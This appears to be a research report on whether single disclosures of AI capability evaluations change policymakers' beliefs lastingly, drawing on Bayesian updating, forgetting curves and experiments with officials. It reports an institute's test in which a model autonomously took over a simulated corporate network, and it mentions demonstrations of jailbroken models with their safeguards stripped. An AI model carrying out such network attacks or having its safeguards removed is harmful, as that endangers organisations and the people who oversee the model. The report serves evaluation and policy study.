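# Do One-Off Disclosures of AI Evaluations Change Policymakers' Beliefs for Good?

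## What is disclosed, to whom, and what would count as a lasting change

AI companies, along with some government institutes and independent organizations, run capability evaluations, which measure whether an AI system can complete some task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. They share some of the results with ministers, legislators, civil servants and the public. A one-off disclosure gives policymakers a result once, in a report, briefing or demonstration, with no plan to update them later. Repeated reporting gives the same readers results at intervals, on measures they can compare over time. It is an open question whether a one-off disclosure changes what policymakers believe for months or only for days, and whether repeated reporting does better.

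The answer matters because governments decide partly on results that they cannot produce or check alone. The EU's AI Act, for example, already uses benchmark performance to sort models by risk, according to *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). Much of what developers know about their own products remains proprietary, and commercial considerations often make it hard for them to share their risk assessments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Outsiders test largely on the companies' terms. No law requires developers to give them access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of AI models, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model but got four. An independent evaluation often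 needs 20 or more, according to a voluntary standard in the field.

A briefing takes an hour or two, but a bill may take a year or more to reach a vote, so a belief formed at the briefing must last until then to inform the vote.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, examined Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic, an AI company, had announced on 7 April but held back from general release because of its hacking ability. In one test, a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take humans about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish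 all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI concluded from this that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it access. It did not conclude that the model could take over a well-run bank, because the simulated network had no active defenders and little of the defensive software a real one would have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack, so the result does not show how often a model would do so unprompted, or how many criminals would try such an attack.

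Ten attempts is also a small sample. By the usual exact calculation, three successes in ten fit an underlying success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never finished. An official who remembered the April results exactly would have been out of date within weeks. This complicates measuring lasting beliefs, because a belief can persist after it has become wrong.

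Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a disclosure when it first appears. Salaudeen and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether what someone claims matches what was tested. Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. They argue that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It does not establish general scientific reasoning, though some developers have claimed that it does.

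Comparisons with humans can also mislead. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge what an AI system can do by how hard the task is for humans. Someone who judges this way and hears "20 hours of expert work" will assume that the model can do anything an expert does in ten. AISI cautions that models struggle with some tasks humans do quickly and easily complete others that humans find hard. A disclosure could therefore produce a large, lasting change of belief in the wrong direction, and a study that measured only the size of the change would count it as a success.

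### Cards, reports, briefings and demonstrations

The first disclosure is often the developer's own system card, a document published with a new model that describes the tests run on it. Anthropic (2026) dated its card for Mythos Preview the day it announced the model. The company chooses what the card includes. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern the contents of such reports and that transparency in the field is poor. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card a day after publication and the card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, six days after. The corrections were small, but a legislator who had read the first version would have had to check the card again to learn of them.

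A government institute's report comes from testers who did not build the model, and AISI's account of Mythos Preview gives the test's limits alongside the score. Closed briefings are harder to study. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in two separate classified sessions, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Outside researchers cannot know what the staff heard or how the speakers qualified it.

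In a live demonstration, policymakers watch a model work instead of reading a written result. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that Anthropic executives gave the same committee a demonstration in May, in which members saw Mythos reason through software vulnerabilities. A few weeks earlier, a Homeland Security research centre had shown the committee "jailbroken" models, which had been stripped of their safeguards, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). A demonstration is vivid, but it doesn't show how often a result occurs. Someone who watched a single run of The Last Ones would have seen a takeover or a failure, but could not have learned the three-in-ten rate from it.

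AISI, by contrast, plans to publish trend reports regularly. It released its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Until then, it had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report shows, for example, that models completed 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that ministers intend to use the findings to inform policy decisions.

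Someone who reads only the first edition already sees a trend, but repeated reporting begins only when that person receives the second. If a study found trend reports more persuasive than single results, researchers would still have to work out whether the repetition or the upward trend caused the difference.

### The people in the room and the people who vote

"Policymaker" covers elected politicians, their advisers and staff, and the public officials who shape policy. They do not all receive the same disclosure, even from the same event. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, several lawmakers missed the May demonstration, including the committee's top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, and Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee. Delia Ramirez, the top Democrat on that subcommittee, was due to get a rundown from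 staff, so what she learned would depend on what an aide remembered and thought worth passing on.

Staff are often the first audience for a disclosure, and sometimes the only one. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* notes that neither members of Congress nor their aides usually work at the forefront of science or technology. It adds that civil servants in the executive play a larger part in developing policy in parliamentary systems. A test result may therefore influence policy more in London if it reaches a senior official than if it reaches a backbench MP, whereas in Washington legislators write the laws.

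Some agency officials have to take more on trust than others. GovExec reported that the National Security Agency had access to Mythos, but CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber defence, reportedly lacked full access. A CISA analyst would have had to rely more on what others told her than an NSA analyst, who could try the model on a problem she already understood.

The public hears about evaluations mostly through the news. This report considers the public because politicians answer to it, and because researchers can recruit thousands of citizens and question them again months later, which they can seldom do with legislators. Evidence about citizens applies to policymakers only to the extent that the two groups learn in similar ways.

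### One official, five outcomes

"Changing someone's mind" can mean at least five things. Suppose Ines Varga, a fictional official who runs infrastructure security in a national ministry, attends an April briefing on The Last Ones.

Her **belief about a fact** changes immediately. Before the disclosure, she assumed that no AI model could complete such an attack. Afterwards, she believes that one can, about three times in ten. The first belief is her prior, the second is her posterior, and changing from one to the other is called updating. When asked in October, she still says three in ten.

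**Confidence** is how sure she is of her best guess. In May a statistician points out that ten attempts are very few. Her best guess doesn't change, but she would no longer be surprised by one in ten or six in ten.

For two weeks she brings up Mythos in every meeting. Then a flood knocks out two water treatment plants, and by July she has not thought about AI for a month. This is a fall in **salience**, which is how much a matter occupies someone's attention. A researcher who counted her remarks in meetings would conclude that the briefing's effect had worn off, even though her answer to the factual question would be unchanged.

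Her **policy preference** can also change separately. In April she wants the government to license advanced models. By September, after talking to the water companies, she would rather spend the money on defending their networks, though her beliefs about what the model can do haven't changed. A year on, she may also have forgotten the number but still favour the spending it led her to support.

**Action** is what she does with her powers. In May she signs an order that makes utilities install security updates faster. The order stays in force even after she stops thinking about it and moves to another ministry. If her minister had blocked it, the briefing would have changed her beliefs and preferences but not policy.

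So a claim that a disclosure had a lasting effect has to specify the outcome, the date, and a comparison with what would have happened without the disclosure. Varga might have read about the same test in a newspaper the following week, in which case the briefing only made the change happen sooner.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Researchers deal with that problem by using a control group, people who do not receive the information and so show what would have happened without it. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different information before they answer. Lolacher, who studied members of parliament this way, explains in a German-language report that random assignment ideally creates groups that differ only in what the researcher told them, so the researcher can attribute a difference in their answers to the information. A field experiment randomizes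 who gets information during their normal work, for instance by sending a real briefing to some offices and not to others. A panel questions the same people more than once, and each round is called a wave.

In a direct test, researchers would recruit a few hundred officials, record their existing beliefs, and give a random half the result of a real evaluation. Everyone would answer the same questions that day, a month later and six months later. Another group would get updated results between surveys, to test the effect of repetition.

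A controlled study would be hard to do well because the control group would also hear what was disclosed, from other officials or from the news. If the controls caught up by the sixth month, the gap between the groups would close although nobody had forgotten anything, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude that the change in beliefs had faded.

No published study appears to have done this, or even to have made one disclosure to policymakers and followed up once. A few have come close. In *How Do Organizations Learn?*, Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma ran a field experiment at the World Bank that varied whether senior or junior staff received research findings on generative AI. Findings given to senior staff spread further, judging by engagement with the study materials and by what colleagues recalled. But the findings concerned the technology's effects on productivity, not tests of what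 a model can do. The trial was also short. Shaukat and colleagues planned to randomize across 511 divisions from late November 2023, according to the registry entry, *AI at the World Bank* (2023), and they finished collecting data at the end of February 2024.

Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021), in *Training Policymakers in AI*, registered a plan to randomly assign 300 deputy ministers in Pakistan to a workshop on the benefits of AI for policy, a workshop on its dangers, or no training. They would then look for effects in the government's records of policy decisions. The registry entry lists no results.

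Two other studies asked policymakers about AI without showing them an evaluation. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that narratives about AI persuaded US state legislators as much as expert information did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, tested whether a prompt about AI's long-term effects would change how officials rated its impact on the country up to 2100.

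That leaves indirect evidence, and each kind has a gap. Economists have shown officials research findings and measured how far their beliefs changed, sometimes comparing them with citizens or specialists, but those findings came from fields other than AI. Field experiments record what officials do after a briefing, so they measure action more directly than belief. Most studies of whether the effects of information last for months sample the public rather than officials. So do many experiments with information about AI, such as a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), or the study of more than 1,500 workers in King’s College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). Repeated surveys show opinion moving as AI advanced, but everyone in them lived through the same news, so there is no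 comparison group. The public record of 2026, when US officials saw several striking disclosures and then spoke and acted, comes closest to the real setting, but it is the weakest evidence of cause because nobody can say what those officials would have done without the briefing.

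## Why a belief changes and why the change fades

Someone who reads a test result usually ends up with an estimate between the reported number and her earlier guess, closer to whichever she thinks is more reliable. Economists use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to calculate how far her estimate should move.

Take the simplest case, in which the reader's uncertainty about the true figure follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and so do the report's errors. The precision of each is one divided by its variance, so a narrow curve has high precision and a wide curve has low precision. Her new best guess is an average weighted by precision:

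posterior = (prior precision × prior + report precision × reported figure) ÷ (prior precision + report precision)

Rearranging gives a form that researchers often use:

posterior = prior + α × (reported figure − prior)

Here α is the report's share of the total precision. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023) calls it the learning rate. A reader with an α of 0 ignores the report, and one with an α of 1 adopts its figure.

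### From one hour to four

METR, a nonprofit, publishes a well-known measure of AI progress. It gives models software tasks, measures each task's length by the time human programmers need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours.

Suppose Ines Varga, the fictional official from the April briefing, thinks the figure is 1 hour and then reads a report that puts it at 16. (Her numbers here and below are invented.) The figure has grown by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure changes in doublings. A step from 1 hour to 2 is then as large as a step from 8 to 16, and the gap between 1 and 16 is four doublings. If she gives her own guess and the report equal weight, she moves two doublings, to 4 hours. Averaging the raw hours would give 8.5, so a researcher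 has to choose a scale before judging whether someone reacted too little.

Equal weights would be reasonable only if Varga's own estimate were about as uncertain as the report's. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A report that noisy would deserve half the weight only if Varga were 95% sure that the true figure lay between about 17 minutes and 3.6 hours. If the report's range were twice as wide, measured in doublings, its precision would fall to a quarter, its weight α would fall to 0.2, and she would move only to about 1.7 hours.

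Even when the two get equal weight, her guess and the report are about three standard deviations apart after allowing for the uncertainty in both. A careful reader would suspect that one of them was badly wrong and try to find out which, but taking a simple average ignores that possibility.

Balla-Elliott nonetheless considers the formula a good description of how people update in information experiments, though laboratory work has found departures from it. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) showed subjects a black-and-white grid whose proportions set the starting odds, and varied how long they could look at it. Subjects who looked longer felt more confident and gave later evidence less weight, even though in theory this confidence should not have affected their average answer. If officials behave the same way, familiarity with a subject could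 make their beliefs harder to change even when it has not made those beliefs more accurate.

The people whose beliefs change least may be those whose beliefs most affect what they do. Balla-Elliott gives the example of a homeowner whose decision to refinance depends on house prices. She already has a strong reason to study prices, so new information from a researcher changes her belief only slightly, even though that belief has a large effect on what she does. Standard methods for estimating how beliefs affect behaviour give people like her very little weight. When Balla-Elliott reanalysed six published experiments to correct for this, the estimated effect rose in five of them and more than doubled in two. Similarly, a briefing might change the beliefs of an infrastructure security official less than those of a colleague in the transport ministry, but the security official's change might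 still affect policy more.

### Remembering a number that is out of date

Suppose Varga hears nothing more for a year, forgets nothing, and still answers 4 hours. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the true figure will have doubled three more times, to 128 hours. Her answer is now off by five doublings, compared with four before she read the report.

The report still helped her, since without it she would answer 1 hour and be off by seven doublings. A researcher who compared her with an uninformed colleague would find the whole effect intact, but would find her further from the truth than on the day before she read the report if they compared her answer with the facts. Researchers therefore need to measure forgetting and obsolescence separately, and a reminder of the old number can correct only the forgetting.

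The four-month figure is an assumption, though it is close to estimates published in 2026. Anthropic gives "roughly every four months". The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it calculated 4.2 months from METR's results on software. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days for models since 2023, but at 197 days over its full series. If the doubling time were eight months, as AISI had estimated in November 2025, the true figure after a year would be about 45 hours, and Varga would be off by 3.5 doublings, slightly less than at the start. If it were six months, she would be as far off after a year as she was at the start.

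*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new results METR published in November, shows how soon this can happen. Recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. If a working week is 40 hours, an official who learned "16 hours" in May was more than one doubling behind by November. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer tasks and its earlier figure was only a lower bound.

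Varga's estimate would be closer if she had also learned the doubling rate. Starting from 4 hours and doubling every four months, she would get to 32 hours after a year on her own, only two doublings short. But rates also go out of date. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 in about three months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

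### One report or four a year

Now suppose the technology stands still and only memory fades. In the simplest model, the effect of a report shrinks by the same proportion every month:

E(t) = E0 × r^t

E0 is the effect immediately after the report, t is the number of months since the report, and r is the share of the effect that remains from one month to the next. In this model, the persistence ratio (the effect at a follow-up divided by the immediate effect) is r^t.

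In this invented example, a report adds 10 percentage points, compared with a control group, to the share of officials who believe that an AI model can take over a small company network. We set r to 0.5, so half the effect disappears each month, though measured rates vary widely with the information and the audience. The table compares a single report with quarterly reports, assuming that each new report adds its full 10 points to whatever is left of the earlier effects.

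| Months since the first report | One report | Quarterly reports, just before the next one | Quarterly reports, just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 1.41 | 11.41 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1.43 | 11.43 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 1.43 | 11.43 |

With quarterly reports, the effect settles into a cycle between about 1.4 and 11.4 points. The peak is 10 ÷ (1 − r³), and the trough is an eighth of that. Very little accumulates, because seven-eighths of each report's effect fades before the next one. But officials are freshly informed four times a year instead of once, which helps most if one of those times falls near a decision. Researchers who surveyed officials the day before a report would find an eighth of the effect they would find the day after.

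If the effect faded more slowly, with 90% surviving each month, the effect of the same quarterly reports would settle between about 27 and 37 points. Repeated reports therefore build a lasting change only when the interval between them is short compared with the time the effect takes to fade.

Those larger numbers also show why the effects may not add up. If 70% of the officials already believe the claim, at most 30 points are left to gain. Under the Bayesian rule, later reports should also count for less. A second independent report of 16 hours, as precise as the first, would move Varga from 4 hours to about 6.3, and a third would move her to 8. Measured in doublings, these steps are a third and a sixth the size of her first. If the second report only repeated the first test's result, it would contain no new evidence and shouldn't move her past 4 hours, though it could restore what she had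 forgotten. In that case, the effect would return to 10 points each quarter but never exceed that.

Repetition might also slow forgetting, which would raise r. In *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, people who heard sequences of tones more often remembered them better at first but then forgot at the same rate as everyone else, which gives some reason to doubt this. Tones are very different from test results, though, and extra repetitions at the start are different from a new report every three months, so the experiment hardly settles the matter for officials. Attention could also decline, since an official who reads the first report closely may only skim the fourth unless its results surprise her.

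A constant r is a simplification. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured the effort needed to relearn them later. He forgot quickly at first and then more slowly, and researchers have since proposed many equations for the curve, according to *Mathematical modeling of human memory*. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with one subject, who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists at intervals from 20 minutes to 31 days. They got similar results, with a probable upward jump in retention at 24 hours. Researchers therefore can't tell from one early follow-up how much of a briefing's effect will last. If a briefing lost half its effect in the first week, a constant rate would leave practically nothing after six months, whereas a curve that levelled off might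 leave a fifth.

Some of the measured change may fade because it was never a change in belief. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) discusses experimenter demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. An official who has just read "16 hours" may type 16 to be agreeable, or because it is the last number he saw. If he gives his real opinion a month later, the persistence ratio will look low because the first measurement was too high.

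### What people remember of a test

People also remember some kinds of information better than others. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, found that the effect of statistics on beliefs faded by 73% in a day, while the effect of stories faded by about a third. According to a column for RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, their 984 participants made guesses about products after seeing a summary of many reviews, a single review with some detail, or nothing. An earlier version of the paper proposes that people form beliefs from whatever they recall on the spot, which may be only part of what they know. Prompting participants to connect a statistic with some context made its effect fade more slowly.

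In The Last Ones, the AI takeover of a company network is a story, while the success rate of three in ten is a statistic and the absence of active defenders is a qualification. If a policymaker remembers the story after forgetting the other two, her belief could grow stronger than the test justified, so selective recall can distort a belief as well as weaken it.

### Distrust, rival messages and motivated reasoning

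A change in belief can also be small, or fade, for reasons that have little to do with memory, such as distrust of the source. A company may gain by making its models look powerful when it is about to sell shares, or harmless when it faces regulation. If Varga thinks a developer has exaggerated by a factor of four, she reads its 16 hours as 4. Giving that figure and her own estimate equal weight, she then moves only from 1 hour to 2. If she suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction, she should treat the figure as less precise and give it less weight.

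Outside testers don't fully solve this problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study internal data and interview staff, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Policymakers have to decide how much weight to give a conclusion when they can't see the main evidence for it.

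If a policymaker distrusts a study when she reads it, it changes her belief less at first. If she begins to distrust it later, for instance because she read it in April and learns in June that a company paid for it, the resulting drop in her belief looks like fading. Her belief may also grow stronger over time if she remembers the study's result but forgets why she doubted it.

Rival messages work in a similar way. Days after METR published the 16-hour result, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it concerned only software tasks and that 50% success was a low bar. In November, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam's evidence included internal OpenAI data showing that the length of task AI completed 80% of the time had grown much more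 slowly from June to October than such forecasts implied.

Suppose Varga, now at 4 hours, reads a critic and concludes that his evidence points to 1 hour. If she finds him as reliable as the original report, she moves down to about 2.5 hours. A follow-up would find a third of the effect gone, even though she remembers both arguments perfectly. If the critic is right, she is now better informed. Marcus's objection could also leave her estimate unchanged: she might still believe 16 hours but conclude that a model that fails half the time is less useful, or less dangerous, than she had assumed.

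Motivated reasoning means judging evidence partly by whether one likes the conclusion. A politician may want a test to be wrong because it embarrasses his party, or because he has already promised voters that AI is harmless. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, some readers of METR's chart were looking for signs that it "confirms what they already believed". With a range of 5 to 66 hours, a minister who wants strict rules can quote 66, while one who wants none can quote 5.

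A merely stubborn reader, confident in her prior, gives little weight to any new figure, whether it is higher or lower than she expected, whereas a motivated reader gives more weight to the figures he likes. With an α of 0.5 for welcome news and 0.1 for unwelcome news, he would move from 1 hour to 4 if he liked the report and to only 1.3 if he didn't. Researchers can't tell from a single small change whether he disliked the conclusion or distrusted the company behind it, so they have to vary one thing at a time. For example, they can attribute the same result to a developer for some readers and to a government institute for others, or randomly give some readers a high figure and others a low one. Several experiments have looked for such biases in officials.

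### When the person who learned leaves

Governments also lose knowledge when staff leave. Suppose all 20 people in an office attend a briefing on an AI evaluation and never forget the result. If a quarter of them leave within a year and their replacements know nothing about it, only 15 of the 20 posts are still held by someone who learned the result. Researchers who surveyed the original 20 people again would find that the effect had not faded, but if they surveyed whoever now held the posts, they would find that a quarter of it had gone. The second survey is more relevant to the office's decisions, unless the people who left took the knowledge to more influential jobs.

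A handover note might preserve some of what departing staff knew. Repeated reporting helps regardless of how memory works, because new staff receive the next report. That report also contains a newer figure, so it can update even people who remember the old one.

### How many officials a follow-up needs

A study has to be large enough to tell a real effect from chance differences between groups. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two equal groups the standard calculation is:

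people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d²

Effect sizes (d) are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Detecting an effect of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, requires about 392 people per group, or 784 in all. Detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,568 per group. Even if all 535 voting members of the US Congress took part and answered every survey, a study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.24 or larger.

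Fading makes a briefing's effect much harder to detect, because each halving of the effect quadruples the number of people a study needs. Detecting an immediate effect of 0.4 takes 98 people per group. Once half of that effect has faded, it takes 392, and after another halving, 1,568. People also drop out, so if only 60% answer the follow-up, a study that needs 392 answers per group has to start with about 653 people. Those who stay may be the ones who found the subject interesting.

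Small studies can therefore miss an effect that remains. With 50 legislators per group and a true remaining effect of 0.2, a follow-up would reach statistical significance only about one time in six. The researchers would probably report no significant effect after six months, and readers might take this to mean that the belief had vanished. Even if the study estimated the effect at exactly 0.2, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.6. If the immediate effect had been 0.4, that range would include both complete disappearance and no fading at all.

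Recording beliefs before the briefing helps because researchers can then adjust for initial differences. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations falls by about half, to 200 per group. The two groups together would still require recruiting three-quarters of Congress, and the correlation usually weakens as the gap between surveys grows.

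## Officials shown a single research finding

Few studies of officials are large enough to detect a small effect weeks later. *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) had about 500 people in each group and surveyed them again after six weeks. The participants worked in state and school-district education offices across the United States, about half of them in leadership posts. Nakajima invited 2,567 people, of whom 2,245 started and 2,079 finished both surveys. The dropout rate among those who started ranged from 6.5% to 8.4% across groups, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

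Nakajima recruited participants through a non-profit that offers online training to education officials. People who sign up for such courses may be more open to research than their colleagues, so the results could overstate how much officials in general respond to it.

### The same number, with and without its explanation

The experiment concerned charter schools, which are publicly funded but run outside the ordinary school system. Nakajima described an unnamed city district, modelled on Boston, and asked how much attending a charter school would change a student's maths scores. Each official named three possible effects and gave each a probability, which showed both their best guess and how sure they were. The average guess was 0.03 standard deviations, or practically nothing, whereas a study of Boston's actual charter school expansion had found 0.22.

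Nakajima then divided the officials at random into four groups. The first received no information, and the second saw a forecast of 0.04 from other policymakers. The third saw researchers' estimate from earlier studies, 0.25, with a 95% range from 0.16 to 0.34. The fourth saw the same estimate and a short, plain-language explanation of how researchers had reached it. Some charter schools award places by lottery, so researchers can compare children who won a place with those who lost, knowing that only luck separated them.

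Everyone guessed again straight away, and once more six weeks later. The table gives the weight the average official put on the researchers' estimate (α in the earlier formula).

| What officials saw | Weight the same day | Weight six weeks later | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 35.5% | 7.2% | 0.20 |
| The estimate and the explanation | 34.3% | 20.2% | 0.59 |

If Nakajima had stopped after the first survey, the explanation would have looked useless. Its whole benefit appeared later.

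Nakajima concludes that the immediate reaction to the bare estimate was mostly spurious, with officials repeating the number or trying to please the researcher. Nakajima presented the second round as a separate study with a different layout, and left the charter school question until the end, to avoid the same problem. But ordinary forgetting could have produced the same figures. An official who remembers the lottery can connect the number to it, and Graeber and colleagues found that statistics faded more slowly when they came with context. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, an institute that publishes a bare score and checks its readers' beliefs that afternoon will overestimate the score's lasting effect.

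The lasting change was also modest in absolute terms. An official who began at 0.03 would be at about 0.07 six weeks after reading the estimate with an explanation, and at 0.05 after reading it without one. Both figures are still far below the Boston result. If the effect of the explained estimate kept fading at the same rate, only a tenth of it would be left after six months, though more would remain if the decline slowed.

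Even the same-day weights look low by Bayes' rule. For an official who took the researchers' range at face value, a weight of 35% would be right only if she had already known the answer to within about 0.07 either way, and the average participant was much less sure than that. Officials may have had a good reason to give the finding less weight, since an average from other cities might not apply to the district in the question.

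Officials who had been less sure of their first guess changed it more. Those who happened to receive the kind of information they had said they wanted also changed theirs more, by 8.5 percentage points. Nakajima found no significant difference between people with high and low scores on a scientific reasoning test in how much the explained estimate moved them, which suggests that readers don't need much training to benefit from an explanation.

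Some officials needed help to see why the lottery mattered. In another part of the survey, officials chose which of two studies they would rather use for a decision. Raising a study's sample from 500 students to 2,000 made them 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose it, and running it at ten sites instead of one made them 14 points more likely. Basing it on a lottery, which does far more to rule out a false conclusion, added 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

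Six weeks later, 34.6% of officials who had read the explanation mentioned research or evidence when asked what had informed their views on charter schools, compared with 18% of the control group. But the explanation made no detectable difference to how officials ranked five policy issues for their own education agency, which they had been told would consider their answers. For officials from districts like the one in the question, the group Nakajima examined most closely, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 30% in the odds of a higher ranking to a rise of almost 90%, so the study could have missed a useful effect. The ranking also measured priority more than preference, since an official could become convinced that charter schools work and still think school funding is more urgent.

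### One sentence from university experts

For *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Nathan Lee (2021) chose topics on which officials might have partisan reasons to resist the evidence. The 690 participants came from towns, counties and state legislatures, and included both elected politicians and legislative staff. They were almost evenly split between Democrats and Republicans, but came from larger and more urban places than the typical official.

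The information was a single sentence stating that experts from several universities had concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified (GMO) foods are safe to eat, or that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing. Lee then asked officials what share of the relevant experts held that view, and whether they themselves supported needle exchanges, a GMO ban or rent control.

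Lee made two comparisons in the same survey. The first was between people who had read the sentence and people who hadn't. The second used only the people who hadn't read it at first, and compared each person's answers before and after reading it. The table converts the changes in Lee's online appendix into points on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score is closer to the experts' position.

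| Subject | Belief, between people | Belief, before and after | Policy position, between people | Policy position, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 10 | 14 | 4 (not significant) | 3 |
| GMO ban | 8 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Rent control | 14 | 16 | 9 | 5 |

Neighbouring answers to the belief question were 25 points apart, so even the largest change was less than one step. The question can also overstate changes in belief, because Lee asked officials what experts think just after telling them, and an official could answer correctly while privately disagreeing with the experts. The change in officials' policy positions is stronger evidence, because the sentence they read didn't give them that answer.

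Beliefs moved more in the before-and-after design, perhaps because its second set of questions began "In light of this information", which made it easier for respondents to give the answers they thought the researcher wanted. Policy positions moved slightly less in this design on all three subjects, perhaps because people dislike contradicting what they said a few minutes earlier. These differences are small enough to be noise.

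Members of both parties generally moved towards the evidence, even when it favoured the other side, which counts against the idea that politicians simply reject unwelcome findings. The results on rent control were less clear. When Lee counted only whether officials opposed the policy, the sentence raised opposition by about 21 percentage points among Republicans, who already tend to dislike rent control, and by 5 among Democrats. Some officials also held the strongest possible position before reading anything, so their answers could not move any further. Lee accepts that the comparison between parties therefore can't rule out partisan bias.

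Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's published code and got nearly identical results. This supports the calculations, but the rerun included no new officials. Lee also took every measurement in one sitting. Given Nakajima's result, it would be rash to assume that a shift produced by one unexplained sentence lasted six weeks.

### Teaching officials to read evidence

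A course could help officials with every later finding, as well as the one an explanation covers. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tried a course on about 200 officials in Pakistan. These officials, described in the paper as deputy ministers, were new civil servants whom the government had selected by competitive exam, and the study took place during their training.

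In November 2020 a lottery gave each official either *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to the methods economists use to tell cause from coincidence, or a self-help book. The officials wrote one essay summarizing their book and another applying it to their job. In March 2021 each group watched a lecture by its book's author and discussed it. About 90% took part, and dropout was similar in both groups.

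Just before the March lecture, four months after the lottery, the econometrics group rated the importance of quantitative evidence about one point higher than the self-help group did, on a five-point scale. The gap widened to 1.5 points after the lecture, but the researchers measured it the same day, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change. Exam results are better evidence, because the researchers hadn't asked for the exams and participants couldn't pass them by trying to please the researchers. In the training academy's regular assessments, some months after the course, the econometrics group scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy.

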